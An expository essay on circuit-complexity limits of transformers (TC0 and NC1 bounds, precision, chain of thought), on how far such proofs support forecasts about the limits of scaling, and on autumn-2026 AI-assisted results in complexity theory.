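# Using proofs about what transformers can compute to forecast the limits of scaling

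## What the proofs say and what a forecaster needs to know

The transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, forms the core of nearly every large language model in use. Since 2019 theorists have used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to prove limits on what transformers can compute. These limits hold whatever data a developer trains the model on and however long the training runs. Whether a forecaster can conclude that scaling (adding parameters, data and computing power) will never overcome them depends on details of the theorems that are easy to lose in a summary.

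### One pass through a transformer

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers.

Each layer begins with attention, the operation that moves information between positions. The layer computes a query vector q_i for every position i, and a key k_j and a value v_j for every position j. The score of j for i is the dot product q_i · k_j, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and position i receives the weighted average of the values. A token late in a document can therefore draw on any earlier token in a single step. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.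 After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into its output, which is the next token in a language model and usually a yes or no in the theory.

The number of layers is the model's depth. Its width measures how much each layer handles at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define width as the product of the length of the vectors, the number of attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side) and the bits of precision in each number. A layer processes all positions at the same time, so developers can spread training over many processors, but it can use only what the layer below has produced. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, point out that a longer input therefore makes the computation wider but not deeper. In a model with 100 layers, information travels at most 100 steps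 before the model answers, whether the question has ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

### Circuits and the classes they define

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, without loops, that takes in bits and outputs an answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the largest number of gates that any signal passes through on its way to the output, which is also the time it needs if all the gates work in parallel. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study circuit families, with one circuit for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. Growth is "polynomial" if it is no faster than some fixed power of n.

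Six classes of problems matter here. The first three limit circuits, the others limit the memory or time of an ordinary step-by-step computer.

| Class | What a solution may use | An everyday problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates, with no limit on inputs per gate | Adding two whole numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1 | Deciding whether a motion passed on a show of hands |
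| NC1 | Polynomial size, depth proportional to log n, gates with at most two inputs | Finding the final order of five cups after a long series of swaps |
| L | Memory proportional to log n | Checking whether a rail network links two towns, if every line runs both ways |
| NL | The same memory, plus lucky guesses: the answer is yes if any run of guesses leads to yes | Checking whether a driver can get from one address to another through one-way streets |
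| P | Polynomial time | Checking whether a conclusion follows from some facts and a list of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" |

Each class contains the one before it: AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P. Theorists have proved only the first containment strict, by showing that no AC0 circuit family can compute majority. Most believe the others are strict too, but nobody has a proof, and in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question.

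The cup, railway, one-way street and rule problems are each complete for their class, meaning that every other problem in the class can easily be translated into it. If TC0 circuits could solve the cup problem, all of NC1 would be in TC0. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) connects the cup problem to ordinary language through phrases like "the child of the enemy of Ann", in which each step rearranges the people whom the phrase might pick out. This kind of task is called state tracking, and another example is following a variable through a computer program.

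### A limit on the architecture, at every length

These theorems are about an architecture, not a particular trained model. The theorist fixes the number of layers, the kind of attention and the numerical precision, then lets the weights take any values. In Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024), the machine learning researcher David Chiang describes the question as the one people ask of any computing device: what functions can it compute? The set of those functions is the architecture's expressivity, and an expressivity bound is a proof that no setting of the weights lets the architecture compute a function outside a given class.

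A proof that no weights let a transformer do a task also shows that training cannot produce a transformer that does it. A proof that such weights exist is less useful to a forecaster, because it does not guarantee that training will find them, as *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, notes.

The statements are about inputs of growing length because the classes don't separate easy problems from hard ones when length is capped. Below any maximum length there are only finitely many possible inputs, and a large enough lookup table, which is itself a shallow circuit, answers them all. Real models do have a maximum length, so one could object that the theory is irrelevant to them. Strobl and colleagues reply that the maximum keeps rising (it was 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo when they wrote) and that some limits seem to show up in short inputs. Their example is parity,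 whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, which transformers failed to learn on strings of 2 to 50 bits. This is weak support for their reply, because parity lies inside TC0 and the same survey lists a hand-built transformer that computes it, so the TC0 bound cannot be what made those models fail.

### From parity to chain of thought

The first of these limits came from Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. Hahn studied hard attention, in which each head takes only the position with the highest score, and showed that fixing a small part of the input can control where every head attends, so that the output depends on just a handful of the remaining symbols. Such a transformer cannot compute parity, which depends on all of them, and for a similar reason it cannot match brackets. Also in 2019, Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo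 Barceló proved the seemingly opposite result that a transformer with unlimited precision that feeds its output back in as input can simulate any computer program. Later work proved both limits and capabilities for more realistic models. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with ordinary soft attention and precision proportional to log n bits computes only functions in TC0 if it must answer in one pass. In May 2023 a team from Peking University identified mathematical problems that should be impossible under that bound and showed that intermediate steps make them solvable. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) then worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved related results for models with constant precision, in *Chain of Thought Empowers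 Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

### The step from theorem to forecast

In their 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Because parallelism makes training at massive scale possible, they saw in this "a potential inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm", though they called the idea speculative. They also noted that their negative results apply only to large enough inputs and to exact solutions, and that their formal setup does not cover a model that reads back its own output.

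*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that progress in reasoning, decision making and modelling dynamic systems requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. This is a forecast about which kind of scaling will work. It leaves room for continued scaling because the paper counts a chain of thought, the tokens that a model writes and reads back before answering, as sequential computation. Informal versions of the argument often confuse this forecast with a forecast that scaling will stop.

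Someone might use these proofs to predict that larger language models will not learn to follow the variables of a long program to their final values. Following even a few variables can be as hard as tracking five cups as they are shuffled, which is an NC1-complete problem. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can track the cups correctly through shuffles of every length in one pass.

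The theorem is about whether one fixed model can be exactly right at all lengths in one pass, while the forecast is about whether a series of growing models will be useful at the lengths people care about, by whatever means their developers allow. The forecast also needs some practical length at which every future model goes wrong. The theorem implies only that each model gets some inputs wrong, perhaps very long ones, so it doesn't rule out that each new model will work at greater lengths than the last.

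A proof about what transformers can compute supports a forecast about the limits of scaling only if six conditions all hold. No single paper sets them out in this form. This working list draws on the caveats that theorists attach to their own results and on the differences between a formal model and a product.

1. The theorem covers the deployed system. Small changes in the assumptions move the bound: with a constant number of bits per number, one pass drops from TC0 to AC0, and with unlimited precision the TC0 proof no longer applies. The system also includes the way people run it. Liu and colleagues separate the architecture, which lies in TC0, from the model, by which they mean the architecture together with its inference procedure, and that combination may not.

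2. The conjecture beneath the theorem is true. For the cups this is TC0 ≠ NC1. Other problems rest on other unproved separations, and a few rest on none.

3. The task lies outside the class. A capability that matters to a forecaster, such as debugging, is seldom a formal problem with a known class. Even where the general problem lies outside, Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel algorithm may cover most of the instances that occur in practice.

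4. The inputs are long enough for the limit to show. He and colleagues trained small transformers on permutation problems of 8 to 128 symbols. Without a chain of thought, accuracy stayed high as long as one pass could track the input and then collapsed, and the length at which it collapsed grew with the number of layers. That is the moving breaking point, observed in a case where the theory applies about as cleanly as it ever will.

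5. No further steps, tools or architectural changes are available. This is the condition that current products most plainly break, because most of them write intermediate tokens before they answer, and many can run a program to do the tracking for them. Developers can also change the architecture, and may have reason to: *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) contains an argument, within an idealised account of scaling laws, that a more expressive architecture scales better on ordinary language modelling too.

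6. Approximate success is not enough. A proof that no shallow circuit solves a task on every input is compatible with a shallow circuit that solves all but a vanishing fraction of inputs. He and colleagues call the best accuracy that shallow circuits can reach the ceiling of the task. For products of the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, drawn at random, the ceiling is no better than guessing, about 1 in 60 (a result that must itself presuppose TC0 ≠ NC1). For most tasks of practical interest nobody knows the ceiling.

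The conditions are not independent, so a forecaster cannot find the probability that they all hold by multiplying their separate probabilities. A system that writes a chain of thought violates the fifth condition, and also the first if the theorem is about a single pass. Long inputs make the fourth condition more likely to hold, but they also give a developer the most reason to allow more steps or supply a tool, which makes the fifth less likely to hold. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the second and third conditions would both fail for the cups example, though a P-complete task might still be outside TC0.

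The error can be large. If each of the six conditions has a probability of 80 per cent, multiplying gives about 26 per cent for all six. But the joint probability could be anywhere from zero, if at least one condition always fails, to 80 per cent, if the conditions always hold or fail together. It is safer to take the conditions in order, estimate how likely each is given that the earlier ones hold, and multiply those estimates.

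The result is the probability that the theorem supports the forecast, not the probability that the forecast is true. Models can fail at tasks that no bound rules out. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that transformers need written steps even for parity and multiplication, both of which are in TC0. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), which compares seven theoretical frameworks on a common set of tasks, traces failures to limits of expressivity, failures of learning, and the way a model encodes positions. So a forecaster who sees a model fail at the cups today cannot tell from the failure alone whether the cause is the architecture, which more training would not change, or the training, which the next model may correct.

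## Reading the theorem: why one pass of a fixed-depth transformer is a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the TC0 bound by construction in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, for models whose numbers have about log n bits, where n is the input length. Given any transformer with a fixed number of layers, they build a circuit for each n that gives the same answer as the transformer on every input of that length. They then show that these circuits stay within the TC0 limits on depth and size. The proof is short, and its steps show which features of a real model the theorem depends on.

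### A lookup table and an adder

Most operations in a layer act on one vector or a pair of vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that a whole vector fits into c log n bits, where c is a constant. A string of that length has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible values, so a polynomial-size circuit can compute any function of it using a lookup table with one entry per value. The circuit has one AND gate per value, which outputs 1 only when the input matches that value, and one OR gate per output bit, which takes as input the AND gates for all the values where that bit should be 1. With a row of NOT gates at the front, the depth is 3.

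A lookup table would be too large for an operation that takes in all n positions at once, because the number of possible inputs is exponential in n. Attention contains one such operation, the addition of n numbers, and the circuit uses majority gates for it. To count the 1s among n bits, it runs n threshold gates (majority gates with different cut-offs) side by side, which test for at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to n. It can do this for every column of binary digits at once and combine the column totals in a few more steps, so it adds n numbers in constant depth. AND, OR and NOT gates alone are not enough, because a circuit that can add n bits can also compute majority, which AC0 circuits cannot.

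The numbers in a model are usually floating-point numbers, each a whole number times a power of two. Merrill and Sabharwal shift each one until it is a whole number, add them exactly, and truncate the total to fit the original format. Because the exponent has so few bits, the shifted numbers have only polynomially many digits.

### One layer after another

With these two devices the circuit can copy the transformer step by step. D stands for the depth of the adder, a fixed number.

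1. Token lookup. A table turns each token and its position number into a vector, at depth 3.

2. Attention scores. For every pair of positions the circuit needs s_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d), where d is the number of entries in a key. This depends on two short vectors, so one table per pair is enough: n² tables side by side, still at depth 3.

3. The softmax total. Softmax divides each s_ij by Z_i, the sum of s_ij over all positions j. The adder finds Z_i at depth D.

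4. Division and weighting. The circuit divides s_ij by Z_i and multiplies the vector at j by the result. All the inputs are short, so a table does both at depth 3.

5. The weighted average. The adder sums the n weighted vectors, at depth D.

6. The feed-forward network. It works on each position separately, so one more table covers it, together with the remaining bookkeeping of the layer, at depth 3.

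Each layer therefore adds 9 + 2D to the circuit's depth, and a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D)L. For 100 layers, the depth is 903 + 200D. The input length n does not appear in the formula.

The stacking argument works for other networks too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, prove that a network with constant depth, polynomial size and finitely many kinds of component has TC0 circuits if every kind of component does. The same holds for AC0. This gives a quick test for a new architecture. A different activation function or position encoding doesn't change the bound unless the new part lacks a shallow circuit or the number of sequential steps grows with the input.

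### Softmax without the table

The lookup table would be far too large to build. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, so its table would need 2^65,536 entries. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) uses arithmetic instead, which also works for much longer numbers.

Dot products are sums of products, and TC0 circuits can multiply and add. To compute the exponential, Chiang writes x as k ln 2 + r, with k a whole number and r between 0 and ln 2, so that e^x = 2^k · e^r. Multiplying by 2^k only changes the exponent of a floating-point number. The circuit approximates e^r with the series 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + …, where about two terms per bit of precision are enough. The terms don't depend on each other, so the circuit computes them in parallel and then adds them.

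TC0 circuits can also divide, even though the school method produces one digit after another. They can again use a series. If the divisor b is scaled to lie between 1/2 and 1, then 1/b equals 1 + (1 − b) + (1 − b)² + …, and the circuit can compute all the terms at once. Computing the powers requires multiplying many numbers together in constant depth, and Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved in 2002 that TC0 circuits can do this.

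Division is about as hard as anything a transformer does in one pass. In their paper on logic, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a log-precision transformer's yes-or-no output always equals one bit of the quotient of two whole numbers, and that simple logical formulas define those two numbers from the input. This holds even for a transformer with a hundred layers.

### Precision and rounding

Real models use a fixed number of bits per number, often 16, however long the input. Strictly, that is constant precision. A head that attends evenly to n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero for large enough n. Merrill and Sabharwal estimate in their logic paper that this happens at about 2,000 tokens for 8-bit numbers, 67 million for the standard 16-bit format, and more than 10^40 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a longer exponent. At the lengths people use, a 16-bit model can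 still spread its attention over the whole input, so log precision describes it better than constant precision does.

A correct theorem can still lead to a wrong forecast. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) proved that a fixed-precision transformer computes only what a certain logic with counting can define. That logic cannot pick out the strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, because it distinguishes positions only by their remainders after division by fixed numbers. Yet Merrill and Sabharwal point to experiments in which transformers learned a harder version, with equal runs of a's, b's and c's. This is consistent with the theorem because its limit takes effect only at lengths that nobody had tested.

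The bound also depends on when the model rounds. Chiang and colleagues assume that it averages exactly and rounds once at the end. Under that convention, even a constant number of bits allows some counting, because the leading binary digits of the average of n bits show whether at least half of them are 1. Li and colleagues object that in practice rounding follows every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. They treat the running total as the state of a machine that reads one number at a time. Rounded addition never reverses the order of two totals, so repeatedly adding the same number can't make the machine cycle between states, as it would have to do to tell odd from even. Machines of this kind have AC0 circuits, so constant precision lowers the bound from TC0 to AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite both papers for the AC0 result, but it follows only from rounding after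 every addition.

Li and colleagues recover the TC0 bound for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent, with log n bits and rounding after every addition. They left the question open for floating-point numbers, which hardware uses. It would be strange if a trained model relied on rounding errors to reason, but their proof doesn't establish that the theorem covers the arithmetic of a real chip.

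Chiang extends the TC0 bound for softmax attention to numbers with polynomially many bits, so a more precise number format will not lift a one-pass transformer out of TC0. The proof can no longer scale every number to an integer before adding, because the exponents can be enormous. Instead, it sorts the numbers into blocks of similar size and adds up each block exactly. Only the two largest block totals can affect the rounded result.

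### Attention, uniformity and width

Softmax needs majority gates because it averages over many positions. Unique hard attention does no averaging, since each head copies the vector from one top-scoring position. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) with the proof that transformers with unique hard attention stay in AC0 even if their numbers are fractions of any length. Long fractions don't help because each layer merges a vector with only one other per head. With a single head, a vector after L layers depends on at most 2^L input tokens, so it has only polynomially many possible values and a short label can replace it.

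Average-hard attention lies in between. The head finds the highest score and averages over all the positions that share it. This averaging lets the head count again, so the bound returns to TC0. Chiang's proof for this type needs no rounding if the weights are fractions and the model has no layer normalisation (a rescaling step found in most real transformers). Each layer multiplies the length of the fractions by at most n, so after L layers they have at most about n^L times as many bits as at the start, which is polynomial in n only because L is fixed.

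Without a uniformity condition, a family's circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated, so the family can solve problems that no computer program can. For example, it could decide whether the n-th program on a fixed list ever stops running, where n is the length of the input, because the n-th circuit can have the right answer built in. Uniformity rules this out by requiring that one simple program can produce all the circuits.

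The first TC0 proof for average-hard attention, by Merrill, Sabharwal and Noah Smith, gave non-uniform circuits. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* gives circuits that a program with logarithmic memory can write out, and Lena Strobl matched this for average-hard attention in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023). Stricter uniformity makes the class smaller and the theorem stronger. The strictest version so far is in the logic paper. As Strobl and colleagues explain, its proof relies on fast subroutines that determine what type a given component of the transformer has and whether two components connect. This version lets Merrill and Sabharwal show, without assuming any unproved conjecture, that log-precision transformers cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with all the minus signs changed to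 plus signs.

The bound still holds if the transformer's vectors grow with n, as long as they grow no faster than a polynomial, because the arithmetic circuits then stay polynomial in size. Extra width does matter within TC0. Li and colleagues show that log-precision transformers of polynomial width can compute everything in TC0 if the weights can be chosen separately for each input length. The bound therefore can't be tightened for these models, and TC0 is broad enough to include sorting, multiplication and division. Merrill and Sabharwal also construct a transformer with 2d layers that evaluates any threshold circuit of depth d written out in its input, so a prompt can supply a shallow algorithm that the weights do not contain.

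The main results for a single pass through a constant number of layers are these.

| Attention | Numbers | What one pass computes lies in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Fractions of any length | AC0 | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Softmax | Constant bits, rounding after every addition | AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Softmax | Constant bits, exact average and then one rounding | A counting logic strictly below TC0 | Chiang and colleagues |
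| Softmax | About log n bits, exact sum and then one rounding | TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax | About log n bits, fixed-point, rounding after every addition | TC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Softmax | About log n bits, floating-point, rounding after every addition | Open in 2024 | Li and colleagues |
| Average-hard | Exact fractions | TC0 | Chiang |
| Softmax | Polynomially many bits, exact sum and then one rounding | TC0 | Chiang |

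### Which assumptions matter most

Not every modelling choice changes what a transformer can compute. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers with polynomially many filler tokens, which are blank symbols after the input that give the model more positions to compute with in parallel. It proves exact equivalences for these models, not just upper bounds. At constant depth, they compute exactly AC0 with constant precision and exactly TC0 with precision that grows like log n. Increasing the precision further, to polynomial, adds nothing.

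Softmax and average-hard attention give the same circuit class, and so do constant, logarithmic and polynomial width. The comparison did not include unique hard attention. At constant depth, uniformity only determines which uniform version of AC0 or TC0 the model matches. Width cannot make up for low precision. A model with constant precision stays in AC0 even with polynomial width, while a model with log precision reaches all of TC0 even with constant width. Depth is the other choice that matters. If the model repeats a block of layers more times as the input grows, it moves up to correspondingly deeper circuit classes.

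Throughout, width times precision, which Svete and colleagues call the volume, must be at least proportional to log n. Otherwise, a vector has too few bits to store its own position. Real models easily meet this condition. A million-token input needs 20 bits per position, and a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits.

The equivalences are for models with filler tokens, but the upper bounds hold without them, so a forecaster can apply those bounds to ordinary transformers. The results are also relevant to quantisation, the common practice of storing weights in fewer bits to save memory. In the constructions of Svete and colleagues, only the activations, the numbers computed along the way, need growing precision, so coarse weights alone don't limit a model to AC0. The proofs all use fixed-point arithmetic, and the constructions rely on rounding. Svete and colleagues warn that the results,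 especially the upper bounds, may not carry over to floating point.

### The parallelism tradeoff

Recurrent networks, which dominated language modelling before the transformer, read a text one token at a time, so they can't process the thousandth token until they have processed the 999 before it. A transformer computes all the positions in a layer in parallel, so in training it can predict every next token in the same pass. The circuit proof depends on this parallelism, which keeps the depth constant and so confines the model to TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal use the term "parallelism tradeoff" to describe how the property that makes training fast also limits what one pass can compute.

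By the composition rule, any network that chains a constant number of TC0 components is provably in TC0. The claim that every model trained at massive scale must have this form is a conjecture about engineering. Training needs a lot of parallelism, but nobody has shown that it needs constant depth.

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers that use filler tokens and repeat their layers about (log n)^d times approach the class NC as d grows. NC contains the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time polynomial in log n. This is the most we can expect from a parallel model unless NC equals P, and it goes well beyond TC0 if the usual conjectures hold. The base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, so the extra depth may be manageable. I therefore see the tradeoff between parallelism and power as a matter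 of degree. A transformer can gain some power by giving up a little parallelism, though it would have to give up nearly all of it to solve inherently serial problems.

Merrill and Sabharwal also mention, without evidence, that the limit could help if a narrower range of computable functions makes the right one easier to learn.

### Before using a theorem of this kind

Many of the theorems are about encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, whereas most language models are decoders, in which a position attends only to itself and earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their log-precision bound still holds with this restriction and with a larger set of output tokens. Layer normalisation needs more care, because Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that it can change expressivity drastically, depending on how the theorist models it. It also matters whether the same weights must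 work for every input length. Allowing different weights for each length makes an upper bound stronger, because the bound then covers more models, but it weakens a proof that transformers can do something, because there may be no single model that can do it at every length.

Both the number of bits of precision and when rounding happens matter. We can infer almost nothing about a 16-bit model with 100,000 tokens of input from a theorem that constant-precision transformers cannot count.

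The proof fails when the model reads its own output, because each new token adds another complete pass after the last one, so the circuit's depth grows with the number of tokens. Very short chains are an exception. Li and colleagues show that about log n intermediate tokens leave the model in the same class, because a circuit can check all the possible chains at once and select the consistent one.

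Finally, "exact" can refer to the arithmetic or to the answers. Chiang avoids the dispute over rounding by showing that the TC0 bound holds even with perfect real-number arithmetic, for any softmax transformer whose output clears the line between yes and no by at least 2^−p(n), for some polynomial p. No physical device could rely on smaller margins. Merrill and Sabharwal say that the limits on exact answers often extend to approximate ones, but only for problems that complexity theorists have separately proved hard to approximate.

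## Judging how firm the limit is: what is proved and what is conjectured

The circuit proof shows, without unproved assumptions, that a one-pass transformer of fixed depth can compute only functions in TC0. This rules out a task only if the task lies outside TC0, and for almost every task of interest, nobody has proved that it does. When a bound is conditional, the unproved part is therefore the claim that the task lies outside TC0.

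The assumption a forecaster needs depends on the task. A fixed-depth model cannot track the five cups if TC0 ≠ NC1, cannot find routes through one-way streets if TC0 ≠ NL, and cannot chain rules of the form "if A and B, then C" if TC0 ≠ P. Each assumption is safer than the one before because the classes are nested. For TC0 to equal P, every class between them would also have to equal TC0.

Theorists often cite stronger conjectures, such as L ≠ NL or NC ≠ P, because their upper bound on the model is looser. If a proof places a transformer only in L, it rules out finding routes through one-way streets only if L ≠ NL. Transformers can solve progressively more of the problems in NC as filler tokens and repeated layers are added, so rule chaining is beyond all such models only if NC ≠ P. For an ordinary fixed-depth model, the weaker statements are enough.

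### Limits that need no conjecture

In the early 1980s Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. Håstad later showed that circuits of depth d need a number of gates exponential in n^(1/(d−1)) to compute the parity of n bits. Li and colleagues showed that AC0 circuits can simulate one pass of a transformer with constant precision that rounds after every addition, so such a model cannot compute parity in one pass at every length. This limit is proved, so no later discovery can overturn it. But real models are closer to log precision, where the known upper bound is TC0. Since TC0 contains parity, that bound does not rule out computing parity in one pass.

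At the other extreme, some problems are so hard that theorists can prove they lie outside uniform TC0. Uniform TC0 lies inside L, and a theorem from 1965 shows that a computer with polynomial memory can solve problems that one with logarithmic memory cannot. Deciding who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on boards of any size, is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, so no one-pass transformer can do it on every board. Theorists have also proved, without relying on any conjecture, that computing the permanent of a matrix is outside uniform TC0. These results are certain but of little use for forecasting the limits of scaling, since nobody knows an efficient method for such problems on any kind of computer.

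### Composing functions with too few layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved an unconditional limit between these extremes in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. Earlier unconditional bounds covered transformers with one layer, and this was the first for decoders with any constant number of layers.

The task is to look things up in a chain of tables. The prompt contains tables z_1 to z_L, a starting value z_0, and selectors w_1 to w_(L−1). The model must compute

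i_1 = z_1(z_0), i_2 = z_2(w_1, i_1), …, i_L = z_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1))

and output i_L. The tables come in reverse order, with the largest one, which the model needs last, at the start of the prompt. With L = 2, the prompt might list the nurse on duty in every hospital ward on every day, then each patient's ward, then one patient and one day. The answer is the name of that patient's nurse.

Suppose that each layer has H attention heads of dimension d and that each number has p bits. Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with L layers cannot solve the task on prompts of n tokens if

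H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

The proof models the transformer as a conversation among players. Each player holds one segment of the prompt, and each layer is one round. In a round, every player sends questions to the players who hold earlier text and gets replies of at most 2Hdp bits for each token in the questioner's segment. A position in a decoder never attends to later positions, so players with early text cannot remember what later players asked them, and the player with the largest table never finds out which entry will matter.

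The rest of the proof is a counting argument. Round by round, Chen and colleagues construct a large set of possible early tables that all lead to the same messages to the later players. After L rounds, the last player sees the same messages whichever of the remaining final tables is real, so it must give the same answer for all of them. But the last selector and the last intermediate value can still point to many different entries of that table, and all the tables in the set would have to agree on every one of those entries. Only a small set of tables can do that, but because the replies are so short, the set must be larger than that, which is a contradiction.

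The proof by Chen and colleagues relies on the one-way flow of information in decoders. Hahn had suggested that a similar bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough on circuits, and Chen and colleagues give the detailed argument for this. Their proof avoids that barrier because it covers only decoders.

The limit is real but easy to avoid. A decoder with L + 1 layers can solve the task at a size that grows only like a power of log n, and so can a one-layer decoder that writes L intermediate steps. The conjectured limit for the cups, by contrast, would hold for every fixed number of layers.

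The size condition is also far from being met in practice. A layer that handles 4,096 numbers of 16 bits has Hdp = 65,536, or 2^16. For a one-layer model of that width, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2^256 tokens, and for a two-layer model, at least 2^4,096. The theorem shows that some limits on depth can be proved without relying on unproved conjectures, but it gives no reason to expect any existing model to fail.

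### The small improvement that would separate TC0 from NC1

A proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would make the limit on tracking cups unconditional. Such a proof may need only a slightly better lower bound on the number of wires (the connections between gates), because any polynomial-size TC0 circuit that tracks the cups could be turned into a deeper one with very few wires.

To see why, suppose TC0 = NC1. Then for some fixed k, constant-depth circuits can find the combined effect of m moves of the cups using about m^k wires. Take a longer sequence of n moves, cut it into blocks of m, and run one such circuit on every block. This uses (n/m) · m^k = n · m^(k−1) wires, which is barely more than n if m is a small enough power of n. Each block now counts as a single move, so the sequence is m times shorter, and a constant number of repetitions reduces it to one move. The resulting circuit has about n^(1+ε)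 wires, where ε can be as small as we like if we allow enough depth.

A proof that no circuits with so few wires exist would therefore separate the classes. *TC0 wires*, an open-problem page, attributes the basic version of this result to Allender and Koucký (2010). It requires proving that an NC1-complete problem needs n^(1+ε) wires, with the same ε at every constant depth. Chen and Tell (2019) showed that a weaker bound would be enough, n^(1+c^(−d)) wires for every c above 1, at all large enough depths d. The weaker bound suffices because the blocks can get longer at each stage, since fewer moves remain, and ε then shrinks exponentially as d grows.

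Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved a bound of the same form for parity in 1997, with c ≈ 2.41. At depth 10 their bound is about n^1.00015 wires, whereas c = 1.1 would give n^1.39. Parity is in TC0, so it cannot provide the separation, and someone has to prove the stronger bound for a problem like the cups.

The gap may be very hard to close, even though it looks small. Razborov and Rudich showed in the 1990s that the usual kind of lower-bound proof also gives a way to tell random functions from pseudorandom ones, which are easy to compute but look random. Naor and Reingold built functions in TC0 that seem to resist any such test. A proof that TC0 circuits cannot compute some function would therefore probably need an unusual method. Recent progress has been on circuits of very small depth. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds* (Nag, 2026) proves a lower bound of nearly n³ wires,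 but only for depth-two circuits and for a problem in a class far above NC1.

TC0 versus NC1 was still open on 10 August 2026, according to *TC0 wires*, and no report of a proof in either direction had appeared by early December. The problem's status is worth checking again before relying on it, given what happened between those dates.

### How established beliefs fared in autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given. Its successes included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate.

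Several other beliefs about hardness turned out to be false. Many theorists had thought that finding three of n numbers that add up to zero takes about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n towns takes about n³. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) gives algorithms that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Anthropic had found these improvements with AI.

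On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps. For every fixed c above zero, that exponent is below cn once n is large enough, which contradicts ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, also with a computer-checked proof. By late November, Cook had reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

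The theorem is true, but it doesn't make any 3-SAT problem that anyone will ever solve easier, because the algorithms differ from exhaustive search only on inputs too large for any computer to store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate the input size at which its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. For the version that attains the main bound, that size is 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, gives a threshold of 10^10,000 variables for Anthropic's algorithm.

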